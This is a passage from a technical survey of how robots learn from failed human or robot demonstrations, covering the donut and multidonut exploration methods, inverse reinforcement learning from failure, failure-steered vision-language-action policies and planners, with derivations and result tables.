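Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”* (2002), tested an explanation that credits the children with less, namely that they worked out the act from the objects. They added one condition that drew attention to what the objects could do and another that emphasised how close together the parts were. Over the full 20 seconds, children in these conditions completed as many acts as those who had watched failed attempts. The failed attempts may therefore have helped by showing which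 parts belong together. Under either explanation, the child uses knowledge of people or objects that a robot given only joint angles and velocities lacks.

### What a robot can take from a failure

Grollman and Billard's robot uses failures differently. In *When robots learn from our mistakes* (2011), a news release from their university, Billard explains that children progress partly by observing mistakes and learning not to reproduce them. The children Meltzoff studied went further and inferred what the adult was trying to do. The robot could not yet infer a person's overall goal, and Ackerman had to correct his account of the work, *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures*, for that reason. The robot tried different things until one worked, and a human observer then stopped it.

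The failed demonstrations are meant to shorten this search. In their 2012 article, Grollman and Billard identify three uses for them. The robot can avoid repeating a failed attempt. It should still search nearby, because the attempt is a sign of what the person thinks success looks like. It can also use the spread of several attempts to decide how widely to search.

The spread among failed attempts can differ from one part of a movement to another. If two failed throws share the same wind-up and differ only in their speed at release, the robot should keep the wind-up and vary the release speed. Grollman and Billard justify this in their workshop paper by assuming that people try to correct their failures, so a person was probably satisfied with the parts they repeated and unsure about the parts they varied. But people can also repeat a mistake without noticing it, in which case the robot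 would keep the mistake and experiment with everything else.

As with the two catapult throwers, averaging failed attempts works only when the misses fall on both sides of success, so it can't replace searching. If a ball must leave the arm at 5.0 metres per second, failed throws at 4.0 and 6.0 average to a hit, but failed throws at 4.0 and 4.4 average to 4.2, which also misses. Meltzoff's adult missed the button on different sides, so the average of those pokes would have landed fairly close to it.

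### The donut distribution

Grollman and Billard wanted a probability distribution that is low at the demonstrated action and high in a region around it. They called it the donut, a pun on "do not".

Start with a normal distribution fitted to the failed attempts, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Ordinary imitation uses the mean, where this distribution peaks. To make a hole there, take a wide normal distribution and subtract a narrower one with the same mean:

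$$D(x) = \gamma\, N\!\left(x \mid \mu,\ \sigma^2/r_\alpha^2\right) - (\gamma-1)\, N\!\left(x \mid \mu,\ \sigma^2/r_\beta^2\right), \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The two weights differ by 1, so the total probability is still 1. The standard deviations are $\sigma/r_\alpha$ and $\sigma/r_\beta$. $r_\alpha$ must be smaller than $r_\beta$, or the subtraction would produce negative probabilities far from the centre.

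A normal distribution's height at its mean is inversely proportional to its standard deviation. Relative to the original distribution, the donut's height at the centre is therefore

$$\eta = \gamma r_\alpha - (\gamma-1) r_\beta.$$

Grollman and Billard use $\gamma = 2$. At what they call full exploration, the height at the centre is zero, so $r_\beta = 2r_\alpha$ and the wide component has twice the standard deviation of the narrow one.

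The distance to the peaks fixes the remaining number. Let $\lambda$ be that distance, measured in units of $\sigma$. Setting the slope of $D$ to zero away from the centre gives

$$\gamma r_\alpha^3\, e^{-r_\alpha^2\lambda^2/2} = (\gamma-1)\, r_\beta^3\, e^{-r_\beta^2\lambda^2/2}.$$

With $\gamma = 2$ and $r_\beta = 2r_\alpha$, this reduces to $e^{3r_\alpha^2\lambda^2/2} = 4$, or $\lambda \approx 0.96/r_\alpha$. Grollman and Billard set the maximum width to $\lambda = 3$, so $r_\alpha \approx 0.32$ and $r_\beta \approx 0.64$. The two components then have standard deviations of about $3.1\sigma$ and $1.6\sigma$. The density is zero at the centre and highest $3\sigma$ to either side.

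For the throws at 4.0 and 4.4, the mean is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the peaks are at 3.6 and 4.8. The second peak is much closer to the required 5.0 than either demonstration was, although the robot has no reason to prefer it to the first. The throws at 4.0 and 6.0 have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, so the peaks are at 2.0 and 8.0 and the hole is at 5.0, the only speed that works. A single donut therefore helps when the failures lie on one side of success but does harm when they surround it, and the robot cannot tell from the speeds alone which case it is in.

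Full exploration is one end of a scale. A parameter $\varepsilon$ runs from 0, where the donut has a single peak as high as the original distribution's, to 1, where the hole reaches zero. Grollman and Billard tie it to the variance $V$ of the demonstrated velocities at the arm's current angle:

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{1+V}.$$

The robot stays close to the demonstrations where they agree and explores where they differ. But the formula adds a variance to 1, so the result depends on the unit of measurement. For the throws at 4.0 and 4.4 metres per second, $V = 0.04$ and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.04, which puts the peaks at 4.16 and 4.24, very close to the average of 4.2. In centimetres per second, the same throws have a variance of 400, $\varepsilon$ is almost 1, and the peaks move out to about 3.6 and 4.8 metres per second. Someone therefore has to choose a suitable scale before the demonstrations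 can determine how widely the robot searches.

### The trial loop and its results

A throw is a continuous movement, so the robot needs a velocity for every angle it passes through. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record several failed attempts and fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions, to all the recorded pairs of angle and velocity.
2. Use the mixture to find the distribution of velocities at the arm's current angle, and replace each normal component with a donut.
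3. Start from a velocity drawn at random, climb to a nearby peak of the combined distribution, and move at that velocity.
4. At the next angle, start climbing from the previous velocity, which keeps the movement smooth. Continue until the arm stops or time runs out.
5. If the attempt failed, refit the mixture with the new attempt included and return to step 2.

The basic version has no reward function and doesn't compare attempts, so a near miss and a wild one affect the next trial only through the numbers they add to the data. Suppose the robot throws at 4.8 and fails. The data are then 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8, with a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. At full exploration the next peaks are near 3.4 and 5.4, so the robot jumps past 5.0 after coming close to it.

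Grollman and Billard tested the method on the basket task and on a second task that also used one joint. In the second task, a foam block stuck out over the edge of a table, and the robot had to hit it from below so that it stood on end. The block fell back if it had too little momentum and toppled over if it had too much. Each training set contained two failed human attempts. The robot needed an average of 4.2 trials to stand the block on end, across ten training sets, and 6.7 trials to get the ball into the basket, across three.

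They then compared the donut with PoWER, an existing method for improving a robot's movements through practice. PoWER averages the parameters of earlier attempts, giving more weight to those with higher reward, and adds random noise. It normally starts from a successful demonstration. It also requires a reward function, so both methods received one for this comparison. The table gives the number of attempts each method needed to succeed, with standard deviations where Grollman and Billard report them.

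| | Block | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, no reward | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Donut, with reward | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 7.67 ± 0.58 |
| PoWER, with reward | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 11.00 ± 5.29 |
| People | 5.2 ± 3.11 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

The differences between the averages are small given how few training sets there were. Three runs of 7, 8 and 8 trials would produce the donut's basket result of 7.67 ± 0.58, and a single unlucky run could have changed it considerably. The reward function did not visibly improve the donut's results. People quickly succeeded at the basket task, so giving up after two failures and leaving the rest to the robot would not have saved them much effort.

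The donut's results varied much less than PoWER's. Grollman and Billard say this is because PoWER explores every part of the movement equally, while the donut concentrates on the parts where the demonstrations disagree. They add that PoWER might behave similarly if its noise also followed the spread of the demonstrations. If so, the donut's advantage has little to do with avoiding the human's mistakes. The experiment can't show whether this is the case, because it doesn't include a version that searches widely where the demonstrations disagree but has no hole in the middle.

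### With more parameters, the person's last attempt is the best guide

The method has problems when the robot has more than one joint. A single-joint arm stays within the range of angles that the person covered, whatever its velocity, but an arm with two joints soon reaches positions with no data, where the mixture's predictions may look nothing like what a person would do. The combined distribution also has many peaks, and the climb can end on a poor one. Two donuts that lie close together can also fill each other's holes, which makes a known failure more likely.

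Grollman and Billard responded with the multidonut. It describes a whole attempt by a short list of parameters $x$, such as the speed and angle of a shot, and uses one broad normal distribution with a hole at each failed attempt $\mu_k$:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, N(x \mid \mu_0, \Sigma_0) \prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 - e^{-\frac{1}{2}(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)}\right).$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the centre and spread of the broad distribution, $\Sigma_k$ sets the width of each hole, and $Z$ makes the total probability 1. Each factor in the product is 0 at one failed attempt and approaches 1 far from it. Because the factors multiply, adding a hole cannot fill in another. To choose its next attempt, the robot draws $x$ from the broad distribution and accepts it with a probability equal to the product. If it rejects the draw, it draws again.

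This solves the problem when the failures lie on both sides of success. For throws at 4.0 and 6.0, the holes are at those speeds and the broad distribution is centred on 5.0. If each hole is 0.5 wide, the robot accepts a draw at 5.0 about 75% of the time. The throws at 4.0 and 4.4 are now the difficult case. A normal distribution with their mean and spread places fewer than one draw in 4,000 above 4.9, so the robot could spend a very long time trying speeds that are too slow.

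Grollman and Billard tried several versions on a simulated arm that played minigolf, where the parameters were the ball's two position coordinates and the speed and angle of the shot. They also used the abstract test with only one correct combination, where colours showed people how they were doing. Six people worked on the tasks until they succeeded, and the researchers gave the robot only their failed attempts. All versions performed about equally when many settings led to success, as in the easier golf tasks.

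The next table shows results from one of the harder single-solution tasks, which Grollman and Billard label "bad". Each row uses a different person's failures, and the figures are the average number of trials before the robot succeeded.

| Person's failed attempts | No holes | Equal holes | Holes scaled by recency | No holes, centred on last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3,356 | 6,547 | 4,331 | 335 |
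| 8 | 13,000 | 274,418 | 176,828 | 64,756 |
| 9 | 147 | 80 | 83 | 45 |
| 18 | 1,061 | 759 | 597 | 420 |
| 29 | 60 | 59 | 56 | 198 |
| 33 | 446 | 135 | 187 | 51 |

Over all the people and settings, the best approach was to search around the person's last attempt, with no holes. It did best in four of these six rows. Holes helped in some cases, but for the person with eight failures, equal holes made the search about 21 times as long. The order of the attempts was the useful information, because people improve as they practise and their most recent failure tends to be closest to success. An unordered set of failures lacks that information, as does a set of staged failures in which nobody was trying to improve.

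Grollman and Billard conclude that the main problem is a lack of feedback during the robot's own trials. The human demonstrators had seen colours or watched the ball roll, whereas the robot learned only that it had failed again. The demonstrations can't make up for this because a dense cluster of attempts is ambiguous. It may mean that the person believed success was near, or that they had exhausted the area and the robot should look elsewhere. A reward function would resolve the ambiguity, but users may not be able to write one. Grollman and Billard suggest asking a human observer to grade each trial as better or worse, which a later section discusses. They also propose using failures alongside successful demonstrations, which the next section covers.

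### Table tennis on a machine that wears out

Grollman and Billard argued that random exploration was unlikely to find their robot's successful movements, but their 2012 experiments did not test a random start. Rai and colleagues tested one in 2013, using the multidonut and a small humanoid robot. The robot launched a table-tennis ball from a catapult with one arm and tried to hit it with the other. Thirteen people played about 20 rounds each with a joypad and hit the ball in 53 of 266 trials.

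Only one position of the racket arm could reach the ball, so the robot had to learn only the launch speed and the delay before the stroke. Starting from five human attempts worked about as well as starting from five random ones when the robot learned the delay alone, but clearly better when it learned both. Random points cover a single dimension well enough, but they cover less of the space with each added dimension.

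This is weaker evidence for learning from failure than the paper's title suggests. The five human attempts could include successes. The researchers also fitted a normal distribution to successful human trials, and during the search they counted an attempt as a hit if it fell close enough to the centre of that distribution. The distance from the centre also determined the depth and width of the holes. The robot therefore had a graded measure of success, which the golf experiments lacked, and that measure was based on successful human trials. The comparison partly measures how close one set of human attempts is to another.

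In the trials on the physical robot, errors accumulated in the motors, so a setting that worked at first soon stopped working. The researchers repeated eight settings seven times each, and none produced a hit after the fourth repetition. The multidonut could adapt by opening a small hole at a setting that had begun to fail and moving to a neighbouring one, and it scored between five and eight hits in ten. Rai and colleagues tested this only with the delay. The average was about six hits in ten whether the search started from human attempts or from random points, so the human demonstrations made no measurable difference, and the benefit came from the robot's response to its own failures.

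### Inferring the goal from a failed video

*Learning Goals from Failure* (2020) comes closer to what Meltzoff's children did. It starts from the hypothesis that a model needs examples of failure to learn the difference between an action and its goal. The two coincide in a successful video, so a model trained only on successes need not learn to separate them. The project uses the Oops! video collection, in which annotators marked the moment when each person's action stops being intentional. It adds written descriptions of what the person was trying to do and what went wrong.

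Idrees and Choi's method, TRACC, turns an inferred goal into a movement. It reconstructs the person's motion from a single video of a failed attempt and transfers it to a simulated humanoid. GPT-5, a commercial model that accepts images and text, then uses frames from the video to infer the intended outcome, write three candidate reward functions, and estimate an interval in which the attempt starts to go wrong. For a football kick, the chosen reward includes credit for touching the ball, for the ball's speed towards the goal, and for staying upright.

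The humanoid first learns to copy the recorded motion. It then earns reward for both copying and progress on the task, but the copying reward fades to zero before a release time drawn at random from GPT-5's interval. After the release time, the robot no longer receives the recorded motion and has to finish the task using its own state and the positions of the objects. A donut would steer the robot away from the recorded motion wherever the failed attempts disagree. TRACC has only one video and no other attempts to compare it with, so it needs GPT-5 to estimate which part is worth keeping.

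The trained robot completed the log walk and the football kick in every test, hit the target in 99.3% of target-kicking tests, and succeeded in 75.8% of box jumps, 56.3% of handstands and 41.7% of backflips. A robot trained on the task reward alone scored 0% on all six tasks. It survived at least 94.6% of its episodes, so it had probably learned to earn the part of the reward for not falling over. Random exploration had failed to find the rest, as Grollman and Billard would have predicted, but the beginning of a failed attempt was enough to make the task learnable.

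Idrees and Choi chose videos whose beginnings looked usable and whose goals were feasible in the simulator, so these rates don't apply to failed videos in general. They wrote the tests of success by hand to avoid relying on GPT-5's own criteria. They trained with each of the three candidate rewards and kept the one that succeeded most often. If GPT-5 had misread what the person in the video was trying to do, the error would not have been detectable from the failed motion, so a person would have had to notice it.

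## What do failed demonstrations add when successful ones are also available?

Recorded demonstrations usually include both successful and failed attempts. A learner that uses both has an example of the task done properly, which failures alone can't supply, and can compare the two.

Failed demonstrations are difficult to learn from because the failure label applies to the whole attempt. Suppose a person steers a robot's gripper towards a mug and closes it slightly to one side of the handle, so that the mug slips. Nearly everything in that recording is worth copying, but the label doesn't identify the mistake. A learner that avoids everything in the recording will learn not to reach for mugs, while one that ignores the label will learn to close the gripper in the wrong place.

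Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, proposed what they believed was the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to learn from both successful and failed demonstrations. They hoped that failures would help narrow down the reward, since many rewards are consistent with the same successful behaviour. For example, demonstrations by a driver who never goes near a pedestrian give little information about how bad it would be to hit one.

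### Matching the successes and moving away from the failures

Their method, IRLF, extends the causal version of maximum-entropy IRL, which picks the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. Write $\tilde\mu^D$ for the average feature totals in the successful demonstrations and $\tilde\mu^F$ for those in the failed ones. Write $\mu_D(\pi)$ and $\mu_F(\pi)$ for the totals that the learner's policy $\pi$ would accumulate from the starting states of the successes and of the failures. IRLF solves

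$$\max_{\pi,\,\theta,\,z}\ H(\pi) + \sum_k \theta_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_D(\pi) = \tilde\mu^D,\quad \mu_F(\pi) - \tilde\mu^F = z.$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy, and $z_k$ is the gap between the learner and the failures on feature $k$. The variable $\theta_k$ weights that gap, and the constant $\lambda$ penalizes large values of $\theta$.

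For any given gap, the best $\theta_k$ is the one at which the derivative $z_k - \lambda\theta_k$ is zero, so $\theta_k = z_k/\lambda$. Putting this back into the objective leaves

$$H(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\|\mu_F(\pi) - \tilde\mu^F\|^2.$$

The learner must match the successes, and it gains by the square of its distance from the failures. Each constraint contributes its own set of weights to the inferred reward, which is $(w^D + w^F)\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists the features. The algorithm finds the success weights gradually, but it can calculate the failure weights directly:

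$$w^D \leftarrow w^D - \alpha\,\big(\mu_D(\pi) - \tilde\mu^D\big), \qquad w^F = \frac{\mu_F(\pi) - \tilde\mu^F}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose a robot must reach a visitor without hitting a bystander. Every demonstration reaches the visitor, but the failed ones all hit the bystander and the successful ones never do. Partway through training, the robot reaches the visitor in 80% of runs and hits the bystander in 30%. With $\lambda = 1$, the failure weights are $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ for reaching the visitor and $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$ for hitting the bystander.

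The first of these weights discourages the robot from reaching the visitor, which it should do. But the success weight on reaching the visitor rises while the robot does so less often than the demonstrator did, and the failure weight shrinks to zero as the robot's rate approaches 100%. The failure weight on collisions instead moves towards −1 as the robot stops hitting people. IRLF therefore keeps the behaviour that the successful and failed demonstrations share and discourages the behaviour found only in the failed ones.

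The failure weights can jump between rounds while the success weights move in small steps, which can make the learner oscillate. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large $\lambda$ and reduce it by a constant factor each round until it reaches a minimum. With $\lambda = 10$, the two failure weights in the example would be only −0.02 and −0.07, so the robot begins by learning almost entirely from the successes.

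These equations also imply a limit that Shiarlis and colleagues don't discuss. If the successes and failures begin in the same states and share the same features, matching the successes fixes the learner's feature totals and therefore its distance from the failures. The success weights adjust to cancel whatever the failures contributed, so the best policy is the one that maximum-entropy IRL would have found from the successes alone. Failures can change the final policy only if they begin in states that the successes don't cover, or if the designer describes them with different features, which IRLF allows. Otherwise, they can only help the algorithm find the same policy sooner.

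Averaging can also hide how failures differ from successes. If failed throws are too slow as often as they are too fast, their average speed can equal that of the successful throws, and IRLF then can't learn what to avoid from a feature that records speed. The designer would need separate features for slow, correct and fast throws.

### The first tests used failures that were meant to happen

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested IRLF on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to a target while an obstacle moves around. They wrote one reward for the successful demonstrator and another for the failing one, then generated each demonstrator's demonstrations from a policy based on its reward. They varied the two rewards to create three scenarios.

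| Scenario | What the successes pursue | What the failures pursue | IRLF compared with IRL from successes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reaching the target and avoiding the obstacle | Hitting the obstacle | Better at the task, similar on the failures' reward |
| Overlapping | Reaching the target and avoiding the obstacle | Hitting the obstacle and reaching the target | Better at the task, despite the shared goal |
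| Complementary | Reaching the target only | Hitting the obstacle only | Better at the task, and lower on the failures' reward |

In the contrasting scenario, ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while IRLF learned that the obstacle and its surroundings were bad. IRLF kept its advantage when the researchers increased the starting states for successes from 5 to 2,000 and left those for failures at 5. Introducing the failures gradually made learning steadier in all three scenarios, but learning was slower in two and levelled off slightly lower in the third.

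It is less clear why IRLF did better. In the main comparison, the researchers describe drawing one set of training states and generating both kinds of demonstration from it. In that case the failures shouldn't affect the final policy, so IRLF's lead after 60 rounds may reflect faster learning or imperfect matching. The complementary result points the same way. There, IRLF scored lower on the failures' reward than the successful demonstrations themselves did, which is hard to explain if it had matched them on every feature. (The scores come from new starting states, so this isn't conclusive.)

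The second test was a standard planning problem in which an agent shapes, cleans, paints and joins two parts in a factory. The true reward gives 0.4 for joining the parts and smaller amounts for cleaning and painting them. The researchers generated the failures from a policy for a different reward, which gives 1 for cleaning the first part and −2 for joining the two. IRLF came very close to the original policy's performance and beat ordinary IRL. But these failures came from an agent that competently kept the parts separate, and a worker who tries to join two parts and fails produces a different kind of demonstration.

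For the third test, the researchers recorded 47 trajectories of an expert driving a real telepresence robot towards one person while politely avoiding another. For safety, they collected the 59 failures in a simulator, where the operator intentionally ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. Nobody knew the true reward for polite driving, so the researchers ran ordinary IRL on each set separately and treated the two inferred rewards as the true ones. They then used those rewards to generate new demonstrations as input for IRLF.

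IRLF did much better than ordinary IRL on the reward for good driving, and the two did about equally well on the reward for bad driving. However, the demonstrations came from the kind of model that IRLF assumes, with the same features. If ordinary IRL had inferred the wrong goal for the expert, IRLF would have scored well by reproducing that error.

In all three tests, the demonstrators who produced the failures were successfully pursuing a different goal. A failure staged this way can differ from a success throughout. An honest failure usually has the same purpose as a success and may differ from it only for a fraction of a second. The overlapping scenario comes closest to honest failure, since the failing agent also heads for the target, but it still seeks out the obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues motivate their method with two examples of honest failure, learner drivers and defective products,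 but don't test it on either.

Staged failures are useful when real ones, such as driving a robot into a bystander, would be dangerous. IRLF's results support using staged failures to show a learner what to avoid, but they are much weaker evidence for keeping failed attempts that a laboratory would otherwise delete.

### Honest failures in grasping

In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues used unintentional failures. People in virtual reality controlled a simulated robot's gripper and tried to pick up a box or a mug, and a physics engine determined whether each grasp held. The box attempts included 87 successes and 33 failures, and the mug attempts included 76 successes and 44 failures. Xie and colleagues observed that failed grasps often differed from successful ones only in the last few steps, when the fingers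 closed slightly away from a stable position.

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every possible reward instead of choosing one. Rewards that give the demonstrated actions high value become more probable. Xie and colleagues add a second term:

$$P(r \mid D, F) \ \propto\ P(r)\,\exp\Big(\alpha \sum_{D \cup F} Q(s,a;r) \;+\; \beta\,\Delta U(D,F;r)\Big),$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability of the reward before seeing any demonstrations, and $Q(s,a;r)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The sum runs over the failures as well as the successes, so a failed grasp still counts as evidence of what the person wanted. That suits an honest attempt but would be a poor way to treat a staged one.

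The second term, $\Delta U$, is the current policy's similarity to the successful demonstrations minus its similarity to the failed ones. If a demonstrated action $a$ was better than some alternative $a'$, the reward weights $w$ must satisfy $w\cdot(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,a')) \ge 0$, where $\mu(s,a)$ is the feature total expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each such inequality defines a half-space of permitted weights, and the algorithm measures similarity by comparing the half-spaces implied by the demonstrations with those implied by the policy. A random search then tries small changes to the weights and tends to keep those that make the reward more probable.

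The researchers measured error as the difference between the rewards earned by the learned behaviour and those earned in successful human demonstrations. With two successes for every failure, the better variant of their method had errors of 0.72% for boxes and 2.44% for mugs. Maximum-entropy IRL had errors of 3.99% and 5.77%, but it received only the successes, and therefore a third fewer demonstrations. Semi-supervised IRL, which also used the failures, had errors of 1.15% and 5.19%, so it achieved most of the new method's improvement over maximum-entropy IRL on boxes but little of it on mugs.

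The reward used for scoring came from the successful demonstrations. It was highest in the region where successful grasps ended, lower in the region they passed through, and negative everywhere else. The comparison therefore measures how closely a method keeps to the regions that the successful demonstrations covered. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the robot picked up the mug, and they ran the experiment only in simulation.

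### Comparing paths directly

Hertel and Ahmadzadeh (2021), in *Learning from Successful and Failed Demonstrations via Optimization*, do without a reward function and work on the path of the robot's hand. They compute an average successful path and an average failed one, and choose the new path $X$ that minimises

$$J_s(X) - w\,J_f(X) + \text{a penalty for stretched or uneven paths}.$$

$J_s$ is the squared distance from the average success, weighted more heavily where the successes agree closely, and $J_f$ is the equivalent for the failures. The weight $w$ is the distance between the two averages at each moment. Where the failed path coincides with the successful one, $w$ is zero and the failure has no effect. This is a simple way to find which part of a failure was wrong, as long as the recordings line up in time and the mistake shows in the hand's position.

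One of their examples shows how failed demonstrations can correct a mistake caused by averaging successful ones. Two successful paths avoided an obstacle that the robot couldn't detect, but their average ran into it. When the researchers added two failed paths that had hit the obstacle, the method found a path around it. They point out that the failures must cover the obstacle's boundaries to guarantee that the method avoids it.

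Subtracting a squared distance can make the best path diverge to infinity. This can happen when the failures are clustered more tightly than the successes, because the gain from moving away from the failures can then grow faster than the cost of leaving the successes. The smoothness penalty and fixed endpoints may keep the path bounded.

The experiments are small illustrations with a handful of demonstrations each. One writing task had one successful and one failed demonstration, and the two standard methods used for comparison learned only from the successful one. The new method's path stayed much closer to the successful demonstration, with a squared position error of 29.2 against 140.4 and 154.0. But its curvature error, which matters for handwriting, was the highest, at 15.5 against 9.1 and 1.0. Hertel and Ahmadzadeh later added other coordinate systems to preserve shape better.

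### Steering a robot policy with its own failures

Many recent robots use *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train them by behavioural cloning on successful demonstrations. Many of these models generate each movement by refining random noise over several steps, which gives developers a way to use failed demonstrations without changing what the model imitates.

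Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, gave such a model, π0.5, two action generators that share the same visual and language network. One trains on successes and the other on failures. At each refinement step, both predict the noise to remove from the movement, and the method combines their predictions as

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{succ}} - \alpha\,\big(1 - \cos(\epsilon_{\text{succ}}, \epsilon_{\text{fail}})\big)\,\epsilon_{\text{fail}}.$$

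If the two predictions point the same way, their cosine is 1 and the failure generator has no influence. Its weight is $\alpha$ when they are at right angles and $2\alpha$ when they are opposite. A robot that later drops a cube may have reached for it in the normal way, so the two predictions are similar during the reach and the correction stays small. The correction grows when the predictions diverge, for example when the gripper starts to drift away from the target.

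The researchers call this adaptive failure-informed learning, or AFIL. They justify the formula by assuming that the error in the success generator's prediction is approximately $\epsilon_{\text{succ}} - \epsilon_{\text{fail}}$. The right correction may not point directly away from a known failure, so the case for the formula depends on the experiments.

The researchers collected failures by letting a trained policy attempt the tasks and keeping the attempts that went wrong. In simulation they used 1,500 successful trajectories, 1,500 failures and 1,000 corrected failures, which a motion-planning program had replanned so that they succeeded. The corrected attempts are additional successes, so their benefit has to be separated from that of AFIL's steering. The table shows success rates in percent over 150 trials per task.

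| Task | Successes only | Successes and corrected failures | Raw failures too, one generator with labels | Raw failures too, two generators (AFIL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one cube on another | 71.3 | 76.7 | 72.0 | 84.7 |
| Lift a peg upright | 70.7 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 90.7 |
| Pull a cube to a target | 60.0 | 92.0 | 82.5 | 98.0 |
| Place a bowl and a spoon | 38.6 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 56.7 |
| Place a can and a banana | 39.3 | 56.0 | 54.7 | 71.3 |

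AFIL added 6 to 15 percentage points to the success rates reached with corrected failures. On the cube-pulling task, corrections accounted for 32 of the 38 points gained. On three tasks with unfamiliar objects or clutter, corrections raised success rates by 25 to 44 points, and AFIL added another 7 to 9.

Corrections helped even when they didn't increase the amount of training data. Replacing half of 1,500 successful trajectories with corrected failures raised the success rate from 60.0% to 82.5% on the cube-pulling task, and by smaller amounts on two others. A failure can therefore show where the robot needs another successful example, much as DAgger collects corrections in the states that the learner reaches. Using failures this way requires a person or program that can recover from them.

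The fourth column of the table shows the results of training one generator on both sets, with the word "success" or "failure" in front of each instruction. On every task, it did no better than the version that left out the raw failures. Labels alone did not stop the failures from interfering with the successful behaviour, but using two separate generators did.

The best-controlled evidence comes from comparing the same trained model with AFIL's steering on and off. Steering raised successes from 120 to 136 in 150 trials for lifting the peg, and from 84 to 107 for placing the can and banana. Both differences remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for testing two tasks. On a physical robot arm picking up a yellow cube, the model succeeded in 25 of 50 trials without steering and 46 of 50 with it. This difference is large, but the test covered only one simple task with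 five starting positions.

More failures brought diminishing returns. The can-and-banana task reached 68.7% with half of the 1,500 failures and 71.3% with all of them. The failures also lacked variety. In the sample the researchers classified, 63% began with a failed grasp, and in another 23% the robot attempted no action.

A policy's own failures have the advantage of showing mistakes that policy is likely to make, whereas a human operator's failures, deliberate or accidental, may occur in situations the robot never reaches. The experiments therefore support collecting a robot's failures after training it, but they don't test whether an operator's failed demonstrations would work as well.

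### Planning around choices that tend to fail

*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents VINE, a system that uses failed human demonstrations to choose a plan. Its planner proposes subgoals, such as moving a box out of a drawer, and estimates how likely each sequence of subgoals is to succeed. The low-level controller, which learns the movements, trains only on successes.

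The planner includes a simple *world model*, which predicts how the scene will look after each subgoal. It represents the scene as a list of objects and the relations between them, such as a box inside a drawer. A failed attempt can be as useful as a success for learning these predictions, because it records what happened just as accurately.

Failures matter even more for the planner's value estimate. At the last step of an attempt, the estimate's training target is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At earlier steps, the target is the estimate for the next step, slightly discounted. If the training data contained only successes, every plan would lead to a 1 and the planner would have little basis for preferring one to another. With both outcomes, a subgoal that often comes before failure gets a lower score. The label on a single failed attempt doesn't identify the mistake, but comparing many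 attempts can show which choices are risky.

In one simulated task, people inserted plugs into a power strip by remote control. The researchers assigned the order of insertion and collected the same number of attempts for each order. Of the 450 attempts, 218 failed, including 175 of the 270 on the three-socket strip. The failures were unstaged, since some orders were harder than others. They were informative about the order because the researchers had assigned orders that a skilled person might have avoided. The second task, with 240 demonstrations of three strategies, was to put an object in a drawer that already contained a box or a can.

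Park and colleagues tried several ways of adding the failures. The table gives average success rates across familiar and unfamiliar versions of each task.

| How the system uses failures | Plugs, without failures | Plugs, with failures | Drawer, without failures | Drawer, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (π0) trained on attempts marked with their reward | 0.477 | 0.300 | 0.675 | 0.508 |
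| GPT-4o as planner, with failures as examples in its prompt | 0.522 | 0.488 | 0.591 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner, with failures as examples in its prompt | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.650 |
| VINE's planner | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.752 |

Adding the failures to the policy's own training data made the policy considerably worse, even when the outcomes were labeled. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem with their single generator, although they used a different model and the robot's own failures. Showing failures to a general-purpose language model helped it choose a strategy for the drawer but did not help it choose an order for the plugs.

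VINE improved on both tasks, with larger gains in unfamiliar versions: from 0.289 to 0.422 for the plugs and from 0.525 to 0.675 for the drawer. But adding failures also changed how the planner ranks plans, from the model's confidence in them to the learned value estimate. The result therefore supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the failed recordings contributed on their own.

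The other tests are less informative about failure. When Park and colleagues trained VINE on 600 attempts by an existing robot policy, the average success rate over four tasks rose only from 0.389 to 0.406, and it fell on the task the policy had been best at. On a physical robot, VINE beat π0 in all four comparisons, for example by 0.55 to 0.30 with an unfamiliar towel. But the researchers describe the 100 demonstrations used there as expert demonstrations and compare VINE only with π0, so the improvement may come from planning in general.

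Park and colleagues acknowledge that their controller has limited ability to recover from disturbances because it learned only from successful movements. The planner can avoid a risky order of plugs, but it doesn't train the controller to rescue a plug that has started to slip.

### Choosing which failures to keep

If some failures help and others interfere, selecting among them might work better than using them all. Miyamoto and colleagues propose a way to select from demonstrations that people have already collected, so the robot doesn't have to generate new attempts. They recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts to lift a cube with a simulated robot arm, which a person controlled with a 3D mouse.

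The method relies on *attention*, the part of a neural network that determines how much weight each piece of the input receives. Each demonstration has its own short list of adjustable numbers, which slightly changes the attention pattern. During training, the network learns to reproduce the demonstrated movements, and an extra term in the objective pushes the attention patterns for successes away from those for failures.

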